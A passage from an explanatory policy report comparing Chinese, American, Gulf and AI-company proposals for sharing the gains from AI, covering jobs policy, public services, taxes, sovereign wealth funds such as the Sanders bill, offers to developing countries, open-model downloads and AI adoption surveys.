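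If unemployment reached around 10% and the economy could no longer adapt, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to control how fast companies replace workers. These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that replaced workers more slowly than its competitors would lose customers to them. This position is much closer to Chinese employment policy than to Andreessen's manifesto, and it would cost Anthropic some sales. For now, the promise is easy to make, because American unemployment is far below 10%.

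OpenAI puts more emphasis on workers who keep their jobs. Its paper proposes that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if output holds up. It also proposes that companies put more into pensions, healthcare and childcare where AI cuts costs. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls these improvements "efficiency dividends" and adds that workers should have a formal say in how their employers use AI.

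Employers rarely share the gains from AI with workers they don't need. In September 2025, the union at SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips for AI, won an agreement that gives staff 10% of operating profit as bonuses. The company was making record profits and could not easily replace its engineers. A call-centre worker whose job a chatbot can already do has no comparable bargaining power.

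### Public services

Under the Chinese plans, many people are supposed to first notice AI at a clinic or a school. The State Council wants every resident to have access to a good AI health assistant, and in November 2025 the health authorities set a target of making AI support for diagnosis nearly universal in primary care by 2030. Experienced doctors work mostly in big-city hospitals, and many patients travel a long way to see one. A village doctor with a good diagnostic system could treat more of these patients near home. Beijing's schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025.

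A diagnosis is useful only if the patient can get and afford treatment. The plans leave much of the cost to local governments, whose income from selling land fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 5 trillion in 2024. Richer cities will probably find the money more easily than the rural counties that could benefit most.

Medicine is just as important in Amodei's account, but he deals mainly with how quickly treatments become available. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process. Amodei wants regulators to decide now when they would accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated comparison groups in place of some patients in clinical trials. These reforms could bring a cure to market years earlier, but they would not settle who pays for it, which matters in the United States, where more than 25 million people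 have no health insurance.

### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

The Gulf governments already share oil wealth in ways that could work for AI wealth too. The most important is public employment. In Kuwait, roughly four in five working citizens have a government job, usually with better pay and shorter hours than a private one. Citizens also get free schooling and healthcare, help with housing and cheap utilities. In Abu Dhabi, the basic electricity rate for an Emirati household is about a quarter of the rate for a foreign one. Saudi Arabia has cut its energy subsidies, but since 2017 its Citizen's Account has paid poorer and middle-income families cash to make up for the higher prices.

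Governments in the region are now trying to move citizens into private companies. Larger private employers in the Emirates must raise the Emirati share of their skilled staff each year or pay a fine, and the state tops up the salaries of many Emiratis who take these jobs. Saudi Arabia has concentrated on training. Albous and colleagues cite an official count of 779,000 Saudis trained in data and AI skills by May 2025, of whom only 9,775 were specialists and 260 were scientists. They warn that the region could end up with a small research elite and a large group trained in short practical courses, with few ways to move between them.

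AI puts the public payroll at risk. Abu Dhabi's plan to bring AI into all government services by 2027 would automate much of the office work that citizens do. The government could use oil money to keep these employees anyway, and their salaries would then gradually become a form of cash benefit.

Most of these benefits exclude most residents of the smaller states. Only about one in nine residents of the Emirates is a citizen, although citizens are still the majority in Saudi Arabia. Foreign workers benefit mainly from their wages, which are often far higher than at home and let them send money to their families. If AI replaces them, they usually have a limited time to find another job before they must leave. The country's unemployment rate may hardly change, because those who lost their jobs have left.

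The exclusion is partial. Since 2023 the Emirates has required most employees, including foreigners, to buy unemployment insurance that pays 60% of basic salary for up to three months, though it excludes domestic workers. Long-term visas protect some highly paid specialists. An Indian software engineer in Dubai may therefore share in the AI boom, while the labourers who build the data centres get little beyond their pay.

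### Taxes and transfers

In a 2021 speech, Xi Jinping described common prosperity as having three parts: first wages and business income, then taxes and social insurance, and then donations from companies and rich people. Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes that year, but they did so during a government crackdown on technology firms, so the pledges were probably not entirely voluntary. In the same speech, Xi warned against "welfarism", meaning benefits so generous that they encourage idleness. He wanted people to become better off mainly through work, and the government to promise no more than it could keep paying for.

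This outlook helps to explain why AI Plus contains no cash dividend. It also shows in existing benefits. Farmers and others in the basic pension scheme receive, on average, little more than 200 yuan a month, and unemployment insurance covers only about half of urban workers. Beijing has softened a little, and since 2025 it has paid families 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, though this is a response to the falling birth rate.

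China's tax system is also poorly suited to an economy in which more income goes to the owners of companies. Personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of all tax revenue. Ordinary investors pay no tax on gains from shares listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and qualifying high-technology companies pay 15% tax on profits instead of the usual 25%. The government could change these rules quickly. Under the current rules, though, a large shift of income from wages to shares would worsen inequality while bringing in little extra revenue to reduce it.

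American governments have a similar problem. Brookings warns that even modest job losses could strain public finances just when more people need help, because so much tax comes from wages. OpenAI makes the same point about Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance in a passage quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026). OpenAI's paper therefore proposes higher capital gains taxes on the rich, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor". Amodei says taxes on the relevant companies and a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Anthropic's framework adds a consumption tax and levies on the use of AI, but the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for mass unemployment.

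The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax on AI use high enough to slow AI down shrinks the activity being taxed, while a tax designed to raise a lot of money can hardly slow AI at all. A politician who promises to save jobs and pay for basic income with the same tax is probably promising too much. The Tax Foundation objects in Fortune (2026) that the soaring share prices of AI companies do not yet reflect taxable profits. This is mostly a problem of timing, but it matters to people who lose their jobs several years before the profits arrive.

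Help also has to arrive quickly. OpenAI proposes cash payments, wage insurance and training vouchers that would start automatically when job losses passed a set level and end when the labour market recovered. Since 1970, the United States has had a programme of this type that extends unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. But as Anthropic notes, its triggers can work late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. In the pandemic, many states took months to apply these extensions because their computer systems were old. Faster payments may depend more on replacing those systems than on new ideas about AI.

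Altman helped pay for the best American evidence on basic income. In a trial whose results appeared in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a control group that received $50 a month. This modest effect weakens the claim that cash makes most people idle. But jobs were plentiful during the trial, so the results can't show how the recipients would have lived without work available.

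South Korea has come closest to discussing a cash dividend from AI at the top of government. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief in the president's office, proposed on social media that the country consider a "citizen dividend" paid from the AI industry's excess profits. By then, Samsung and SK hynix had reached market values of around a trillion dollars. 鲍 quotes Kim as wanting South Korea to be the first country to return such profits to its people. The stock market fell by as much as 5% after the proposal, and officials quickly explained that he did not mean a windfall tax on companies. Without a new tax, the most likely source of money for the dividend is extra revenue from existing taxes during a boom.

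Kim's idea avoids the Tax Foundation's objection because South Korea's chipmakers already earn large profits from selling hardware for others' AI projects. But the memory chip business is highly cyclical. SK hynix made a heavy loss in 2023, and a dividend that depended on chip profits would have disappeared that year.

### Shares for everyone

Altman proposed public ownership long before OpenAI did, suggesting an "American Equity Fund" in a 2021 essay. The central idea, as Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, was to tax companies above a certain value at 2.5% of that value every year, payable in shares. A similar tax on private land would have added cash. Altman guessed that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

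OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund is vaguer. It would invest in AI developers and other companies that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper doesn't specify where the initial money would come from, leaving that to policymakers and AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was suggesting each leading company give the government 5%. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. When Trump first spoke publicly about sharing AI companies' equity with Americans, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for doing so.

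The tax act of July 2025 already provides one form of ownership. It created investment accounts for American children and gives $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and let people draw on them for retraining or moving house. The White House also seems to favor ownership. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving people a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution", meaning people own assets from the start instead of receiving cash later.

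Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, objects that the accounts can hold only index funds and therefore no stake in AI companies. This exaggerates the problem, because American index funds already own large amounts of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The real weakness is that the money takes years to grow. A $1,000 deposit that grows by 6% a year is worth about $2,850 after 18 years, which will not help a parent who loses a job next year. Anthropic itself says that the accounts can't cushion job losses in the near term.

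China has a version of public ownership that its leaders describe as pension policy. Since 2017 the government has moved 10% of the state's shares in many state-owned companies into funds that support pensions. This gives future pensioners an indirect stake in state telecoms operators and banks, but not in private developers such as DeepSeek. The Gulf's state funds own far more of the AI industry, but their returns reach citizens through the government's budget and investment projects, and MGX does not pay Emiratis an annual dividend.

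### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to hold 50% afterwards. A company with both AI and other businesses would first have to separate them. The government would also receive a matching number of shares whenever a company later issued more, including shares for its staff, although the bill's supporters call the measure a one-time tax.

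The idea came from two legal scholars. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, told GW Today that three Senate offices contacted him within a week of his posting the draft in October 2025 (*How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*). The scholars never specified a tax rate, so the 50% figure is Sanders's own.

Sanders compares the fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Cameron objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. One difference is that Norway's and Alaska's oil belonged to the public from the start. Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on humanity's books, code, art and conversations without paying for them. LPE Project, a left-wing forum on law and economics, likewise argues that the models would be worthless without the public's data. This is a good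 argument for payment, but it doesn't support the bill's choice of beneficiaries, because much of the training material came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing.

The bill also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates Anthropic's position. Anthropic's earlier policy list included wealth funds for extreme scenarios, but the company cautioned that the ideas on it did not necessarily represent its positions. Its newer framework still lists such funds only as candidates for further research.

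Sanders's proposal has more support among voters than in Congress. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The idea is popular at first hearing, but support might well fall once people heard about property rights and lost investment, and the wording of such questions can change the answers considerably. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

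### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. This is the fund's value multiplied by the payout rate, then divided by the population. A more cautious payout of 4% would be $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million people.

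That figure depends on share prices and on which shares the government takes. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, all of them together are worth $14 trillion. If the bill instead required each company to issue new shares equal to 50% of its existing ones, a company with 100 shares would issue 50 more, and the public would own 50 out of 150, or a third. Sanders's bill requires that company to issue 100 new shares, which gives the public half.

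Congress could also leave existing shares alone and take a matching number only when companies issue new ones. The last two rows of the table assume that companies issue 2% a year to staff and investors and that the companies' total value stays at $14 trillion.

| What the government takes | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each company | $7 trillion | $820 |
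| Half, after share values halve | $3.5 trillion | $410 |
| New shares equal to 50% of existing ones | $4.7 trillion | $550 |
| The same, after share values halve | $2.3 trillion | $275 |
| Matching shares on future issues only, after one year | $0.27 trillion | $32 |
| The same, after ten years | $2.3 trillion | $270 |

A gift of 5% from all the same companies would pay about $80 a person. OpenAI's reported offer of $42 billion would pay $5 a person. Altman's old levy was far more ambitious. At 2.5% of $14 trillion, it would raise $350 billion a year, the same amount Sanders's fund would pay out at 5%.

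All these figures depend on the fund having enough cash to pay out. Cameron objects that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and says the promised 5% is about ten times the usual yield. With dividends of 0.5%, the $7 trillion fund would receive only $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make up the difference. Cameron concludes that the government must choose between spending the money and keeping its shareholder votes. But it could do some of both for a long time, since a fund that sold 4% of its shares every year would still own about a third of each company after a decade.

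Even the full $820 would replace little more than 1% of a lost salary, since a typical full-time American worker earns around $60,000 a year.

### How secure are the benefits?

Many of the largest promises have no legal force yet. The table sorts the main ones by their status in December 2026.

| Route | Law or binding rule | Budget or current practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and access | | Free chatbots, Gulf utility subsidies | OpenAI's "right to AI" |
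| Jobs and wages | Chinese limits on dismissal, Emirati hiring quotas | Gulf public payrolls and salary top-ups | Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, 32-hour week |
| Public services | AI lessons in Beijing's schools | AI in Chinese clinics, free Gulf healthcare for citizens | Faster American drug approval |
| Taxes and transfers | Unemployment insurance in the US, China and the Emirates | Saudi Citizen's Account, Chinese childcare subsidy | Korean citizen dividend, basic income, taxes on AI |
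| Ownership | American children's accounts, Chinese state shares for pensions | Gulf state funds | Public Wealth Fund, Sanders bill, gifts of 5% |

A payment linked to share prices can fall sharply even after it becomes law. Sanders's office replies that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If share prices halved, the fund and the payments would halve too. Cameron adds that prices would fall as soon as investors expected the government to take half of each company and slow it down.

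A better reply is that the fund would work like insurance. If AI takes over much of people's paid work, its owners should become richer, and the fund would pay most when people most needed it. If AI disappoints, the payments would shrink, but people would keep their jobs. The insurance would fail if developers competed so fiercely that AI replaced workers while earning little for its owners, as the Chinese price war suggests could happen. Consumers would then get the cheap intelligence that Altman promised, but the fund would have little to distribute. OpenAI's plan to invest across the whole economy protects against this better than a fund that owns only AI companies, because the profits would probably go to the businesses that use AI.

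Politicians can also change the payments. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would have to approve the money each year. Alaska sets a formula for its oil dividend in state law, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's highest court later ruled that the legislature may decide the amount annually. Sanders's bill lists Alaska dividends of $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans have still received a dividend every year since 1982.

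To keep any one president from controlling the fund, Sanders's bill puts seven commissioners in charge of it. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance. These protections are weaker than they look, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several similar commissions while their court cases continued. Individual accounts are safer in this respect because, although a government can stop adding money to them, taking back what people already own is much harder. Kim's dividend and the Gulf's benefits lack this protection, and a Gulf ruler can change a subsidy by decree.

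The hardest objection is that people could lose power if their work is no longer needed. Workers can strike or take their skills to another employer, and governments need the taxes they pay. People who live on a dividend lack this leverage, so whoever controls the payment has less reason to listen to them. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, where a government that needs little tax from its people can more easily refuse them a say. Amodei shares part of this concern. He considers meaning, purpose and agency ultimately more important than income, and wants policy to gain time by slowing job losses.

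LPE Project gives the best defence of public ownership. Sanders's fund would have seats on company boards, so the public would get a say in how the companies are run as well as payments. The bill also lets the fund's directors put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, though this would probably reduce the dividends. Pensioners are a more familiar example of public influence, since they rarely strike but have protected their benefits better than almost any other group in most rich democracies by voting in large numbers. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

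These replies depend on elections, so they are much weaker in China and the Gulf. Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, but wildcat strikes and the fear of unrest give officials a strong reason to protect jobs. A Chinese citizen who received a generous AI dividend instead of a job would lose much of that influence without gaining a vote. Xi's preference for work over welfare may therefore leave ordinary people with more power than a large cash payment would, although he has defended it for different reasons.

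## What is offered to other countries?

A Chinese worker can worry local officials by going on strike, and an American can vote for higher taxes on AI companies. People in Kenya or Indonesia have no such influence over the companies that build frontier models, so they depend on what those companies and their home governments choose to offer.

| Offer | What the recipient gets | What it gives up or risks | Position in December 2026 |
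|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Model files to run and adapt | Later versions may be closed | Hundreds of models available |
| Chinese training and regional centres | Courses, joint projects, weather warnings | Pressure to support Beijing on AI rules | Promises covering five years |
| American export packages | A complete working system | Chinese partners, independence from US licences | 33 approved packages |
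| OpenAI for Countries | Local data centre, adapted ChatGPT, start-up fund | Money for Stargate, reliance on one supplier | First site planned to open in Abu Dhabi in 2026 |
| Gulf investment | Capital and data centres | Part of the ownership and profits | Shares in American laboratories, pledges elsewhere |

### China's free models and training places

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as an "international public good" and makes 13 appeals to governments, companies and researchers. It encourages leading AI countries to help poorer ones build data centres and joint laboratories, train people and assemble datasets. It also supports cross-border open-source communities. However, most of the appeals begin with "we need to", and the plan contains no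 budget or deadline.

The first promises with specific numbers came a year later. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Chinese ministries issued a follow-up plan on the same day, covering eight areas including data, computing power and digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

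The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the world's roughly 130 developing countries. That could help a ministry write its first AI law, but it won't train a workforce. The weather system may do more good, because flood warnings help even people who have never used a chatbot.

Chinese companies have given other countries far more than the Chinese government has, by publishing their models' weights, or trained parameters. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without an account, keep medical records inside the country and retrain the model in a local language. The downloaded model also keeps working if the supplier later withdraws access. With a closed American model, the customer sends each request to the supplier's servers and loses the service if the supplier or its government cuts off access. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models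 hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions one such case, a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in summer 2026.

Hardware is the main obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Small models run on a laptop, but users who want the best ones often have to rent computing power. Alibaba sells its Qwen models through its own cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, and customers of that service are nearly as dependent on Alibaba as ChatGPT users are on OpenAI.

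Later models may not be free. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. Companies also have their own reasons to stop releasing weights. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, Ngai and Leung (2026) quote Chloe Fang, the founder of a video company, as saying that Chinese firms often use open models as a "global hook" and then release better closed ones. Foreign governments could keep the models they have already downloaded, but without updates those models would soon fall behind.

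### American systems for sale

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the rules the following April. A group of companies must cover five layers: hardware, data preparation, models, security, and applications for a field such as health or farming. Normally, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the company behind the model should be at least 51% American-owned. The group can't include partners or open-weight models from "countries of concern", which include China. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the model, but only for its own country.

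American diplomats then offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. The sellers may get faster export licence reviews and introductions to federal lenders, though the government guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. For a health ministry with few engineers, a complete system is more useful than a file of model weights. But the ministry has to pay for it and may need the US government's permission whenever it wants more advanced chips.

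Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that Commerce approved the first 33 packages on 16 November and, from the end of that month, would accept applications for single deals that do not include all five layers. Much remains to be done before approved packages are delivered. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce illustrates this problem because it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

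The US government has more influence over who gets chips. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) reports that officials agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028. Only 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their activities. A Malaysian start-up may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American company in Kuala Lumpur than to buy chips itself. The bureau's only stated reason for the requirement is a high risk of diversion,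 but Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are also founding members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization.

OpenAI launched a separate programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. The company offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to the local language and culture, and set up a start-up fund with both local money and its own (OpenAI, 2025). It wanted ten projects in the first phase. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, which OpenAI linked to "continued US-led AI leadership". A country has to be fairly rich to accept those terms. Local data centres don't remove all the legal risk, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

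OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", but its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where citizens can't vote out their rulers. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts of the one-gigawatt site to open in 2026. It made a weaker commitment in Britain, saying it would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips there in early 2026.

### Gulf money and the wider region

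Most of the Gulf's AI money abroad has gone to rich countries. MGX owns shares in American laboratories, and the Emirates promised to finance American data centres in return for chips. In February 2025 the Emirates announced plans for a one-gigawatt campus in France, costing €30 billion to €50 billion. The host country gets capital and construction work, and the Gulf investors keep a share of the profits.

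The offers to poorer countries are much smaller. In 2024 G42 and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy. The Emirates promised another $1 billion for AI projects across Africa in November 2025. Even if both sums arrive in full, they will total less than a tenth of the French plan.

Emirati and American officials also present Abu Dhabi's data centres as a service to the region, because nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of them. Being that close saves a user in Mumbai a fraction of a second, which hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer. The benefit to Indian customers therefore depends on what they would pay. Emirati institutions have already provided a more definite benefit to neighbours by releasing open-weight models, including Jais for Arabic and Nanda for Hindi.

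### Could AI make poor countries grow faster?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. He thought this could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's present level within five to ten years, but warned that it wouldn't happen by default.

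Even growth of 20% a year might not bring the region to China's income level within ten years. Amodei puts the region's income at $2,000 a person, which would rise to about $12,400 after ten years at that rate, close to China's roughly $13,000. But he was describing the growth of whole economies, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year. Allowing for that, income per person would reach about $4,400 after five years and $9,700 after ten. China grew by about 10% a year in its best decades.

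By June 2026, Amodei was putting more emphasis on who would be allowed to share the gains. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among members and deny them to adversaries. Coordinated policies, such as common rules for approving medicines, could bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression.

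Amodei's proposed coalition is hard to reconcile with the government's export programme. He thinks that treating AI as a trade product to spread worldwide badly underestimates its military importance. The coalition would also require more of its members than the Commerce Department does of its customers. A poor country with an authoritarian government might have to choose between faster growth and its surveillance system, and if its rulers kept the surveillance, its citizens could lose the growth.

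### What the download figures show

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Of the new adapted versions that appeared in February 2026, 70% were based on Chinese models.

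In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models. Rai described this as six months' worth and compared it with 418 million for Google. But CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) says the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms, whereas Google's figure covers only Hugging Face in 2026. Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on that site that year, so its lead over Google was about five to one, not seven to one. Alibaba also counts more than 300,000 models built on Qwen, about twice the 151,448 in a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

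Download counts don't directly measure use. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that serves a million customers with one downloaded copy counts once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Some large American models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, were far more popular than is usual for their size. Still, the Chinese lead also appears in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The Chinese share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

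These figures classify models by where their developers are based and don't show where the users live. A download in San Francisco counts the same as one in Nairobi, and Ngai and Leung quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee as saying many American institutions use Chinese models, so the totals can't show how much poorer countries have gained. National projects are better evidence. In late 2025 Singapore's government-backed AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier ones.

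### Influence and the choice of suppliers

Critics say all these offers are ways of gaining influence, and officials' statements largely support this view. The International Trade Administration quotes one of its leaders as wanting the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Its rules also favour packages for markets where American support could persuade a buyer not to choose Chinese technology. Chatham House concludes that China is courting developing countries to win their help in setting international norms.

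Some of these offers give the provider more power over the recipient than others. The US government can refuse a chip licence and OpenAI can close an account, but the Chinese government can't switch off a model on someone else's server. Chinese models still tend to repeat the official line, or avoid contradicting it, on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can change this, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided. A small ministry might not have the staff to do the same, or even to notice the problem.

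Recipients can also combine suppliers. In 2025 an Emirati university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. American export rules let a buyer take only some layers of a package, so the buyer could get others elsewhere. Changing models is often quick, and Ngai and Leung cite research by Andreessen Horowitz that users soon leave a model that doesn't suit them.

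Changing chips and data centres is much harder. Before Microsoft invested in G42, the Emirati company had to agree to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. If a company from a rich country with close ties to Washington had to give up a supplier, poorer countries can expect less freedom. They can combine models fairly easily, but their choice of hardware will depend on what the United States allows and what Chinese chipmakers can spare.

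### The missing share of the profits

None of these visions commits anyone to sharing AI profits across borders. China's plan calls AI a public good but leaves the earnings with Chinese companies. OpenAI's partner countries can earn a return on Stargate only by investing in it. Researchers led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, but none of these offers includes one.

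Philanthropy is the closest Silicon Valley comes to offering other countries something. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company in its 2025 restructuring and promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. People abroad may well benefit from a new medicine, but they have no claim on the foundation's money and no say in how it is spent.

Sanders's fund might pay Americans $280 billion a year, more than the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Divided instead among the world's 800 million or so poorest people, it would come to $350 each a year.

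## Are the promised gains appearing so far?

By late 2026, very large numbers of people in China, the United States and the Gulf were using AI, but its effects on output were still small. Its effects on jobs were hard to separate from those of interest rates, the Chinese property slump and the hiring boom after the pandemic.

### Which country uses AI more?

Surveys differ on whether China or the United States is ahead in AI adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three of them. In July 2024, the software company SAS and its pollster found that 83% of organisations in China used generative AI, against 65% in the United States. The consulting firm McKinsey found a tie in March 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft found the United States ahead, with 26.3% of working-age people using AI compared with 15.4% in China.

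SAS counted any organisation that used generative AI at all, so a bank with one pilot project counted the same as one that had rebuilt its call centres. The US was slightly ahead in full implementation. McKinsey surveyed individuals and found that nearly equal shares used AI regularly for work, 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Greater China led only among people who used it for work but not privately, by 25% to 15%. North America led among those who used it for both, by 42% to 31%.

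Microsoft's figure for China needs the most care. It implies only about 150 million users, which is probably too low. In The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, the analyst Selina Xu puts the number of Chinese users of generative AI above 600 million, up about 142% in a year. This matches the official count for December 2025 by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). Microsoft starts from usage data on its own products and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access, but most Chinese people use AI through phone apps from Chinese companies. One of these, ByteDance's Doubao, has more than 100 million users a day, according to Graylin. CNNIC's count is probably too high, because it includes children from the age of six and doesn't separate daily users from people who occasionally try a chatbot.

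| Survey | Who is counted | What counts as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations | Any use of generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Individual respondents | Regular use for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | Use estimated from product data | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| CNNIC, December 2025 | People aged six and over | Use of generative AI | About 43% of the population | Not covered |

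American use also looks higher when researchers ask people directly. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of employed adults in a national survey in May 2026 used generative AI for work. Use per person is therefore probably similar in the United States and China, and China has far more users in total.

China has more factory robots than the United States but fewer per worker. CSIS counts about 2,027,000 in operation in China in 2024, more than five times the American total of 394,000. China has over 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million, which works out at roughly two robots per hundred workers in China and three in the United States. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

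Figures for the Gulf are scarce. Microsoft's November 2025 report ranked the United Arab Emirates first in the world for AI use, with 59.4% of working-age people using it. That figure mostly reflects foreign workers, many of whom came for office jobs where AI is useful.

### Four adoption rates for American business

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% had, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The rate was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. It was about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the period to early May.

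Other sources give much higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's latest survey, found that 89% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in a sample from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September. Gallup found in August that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

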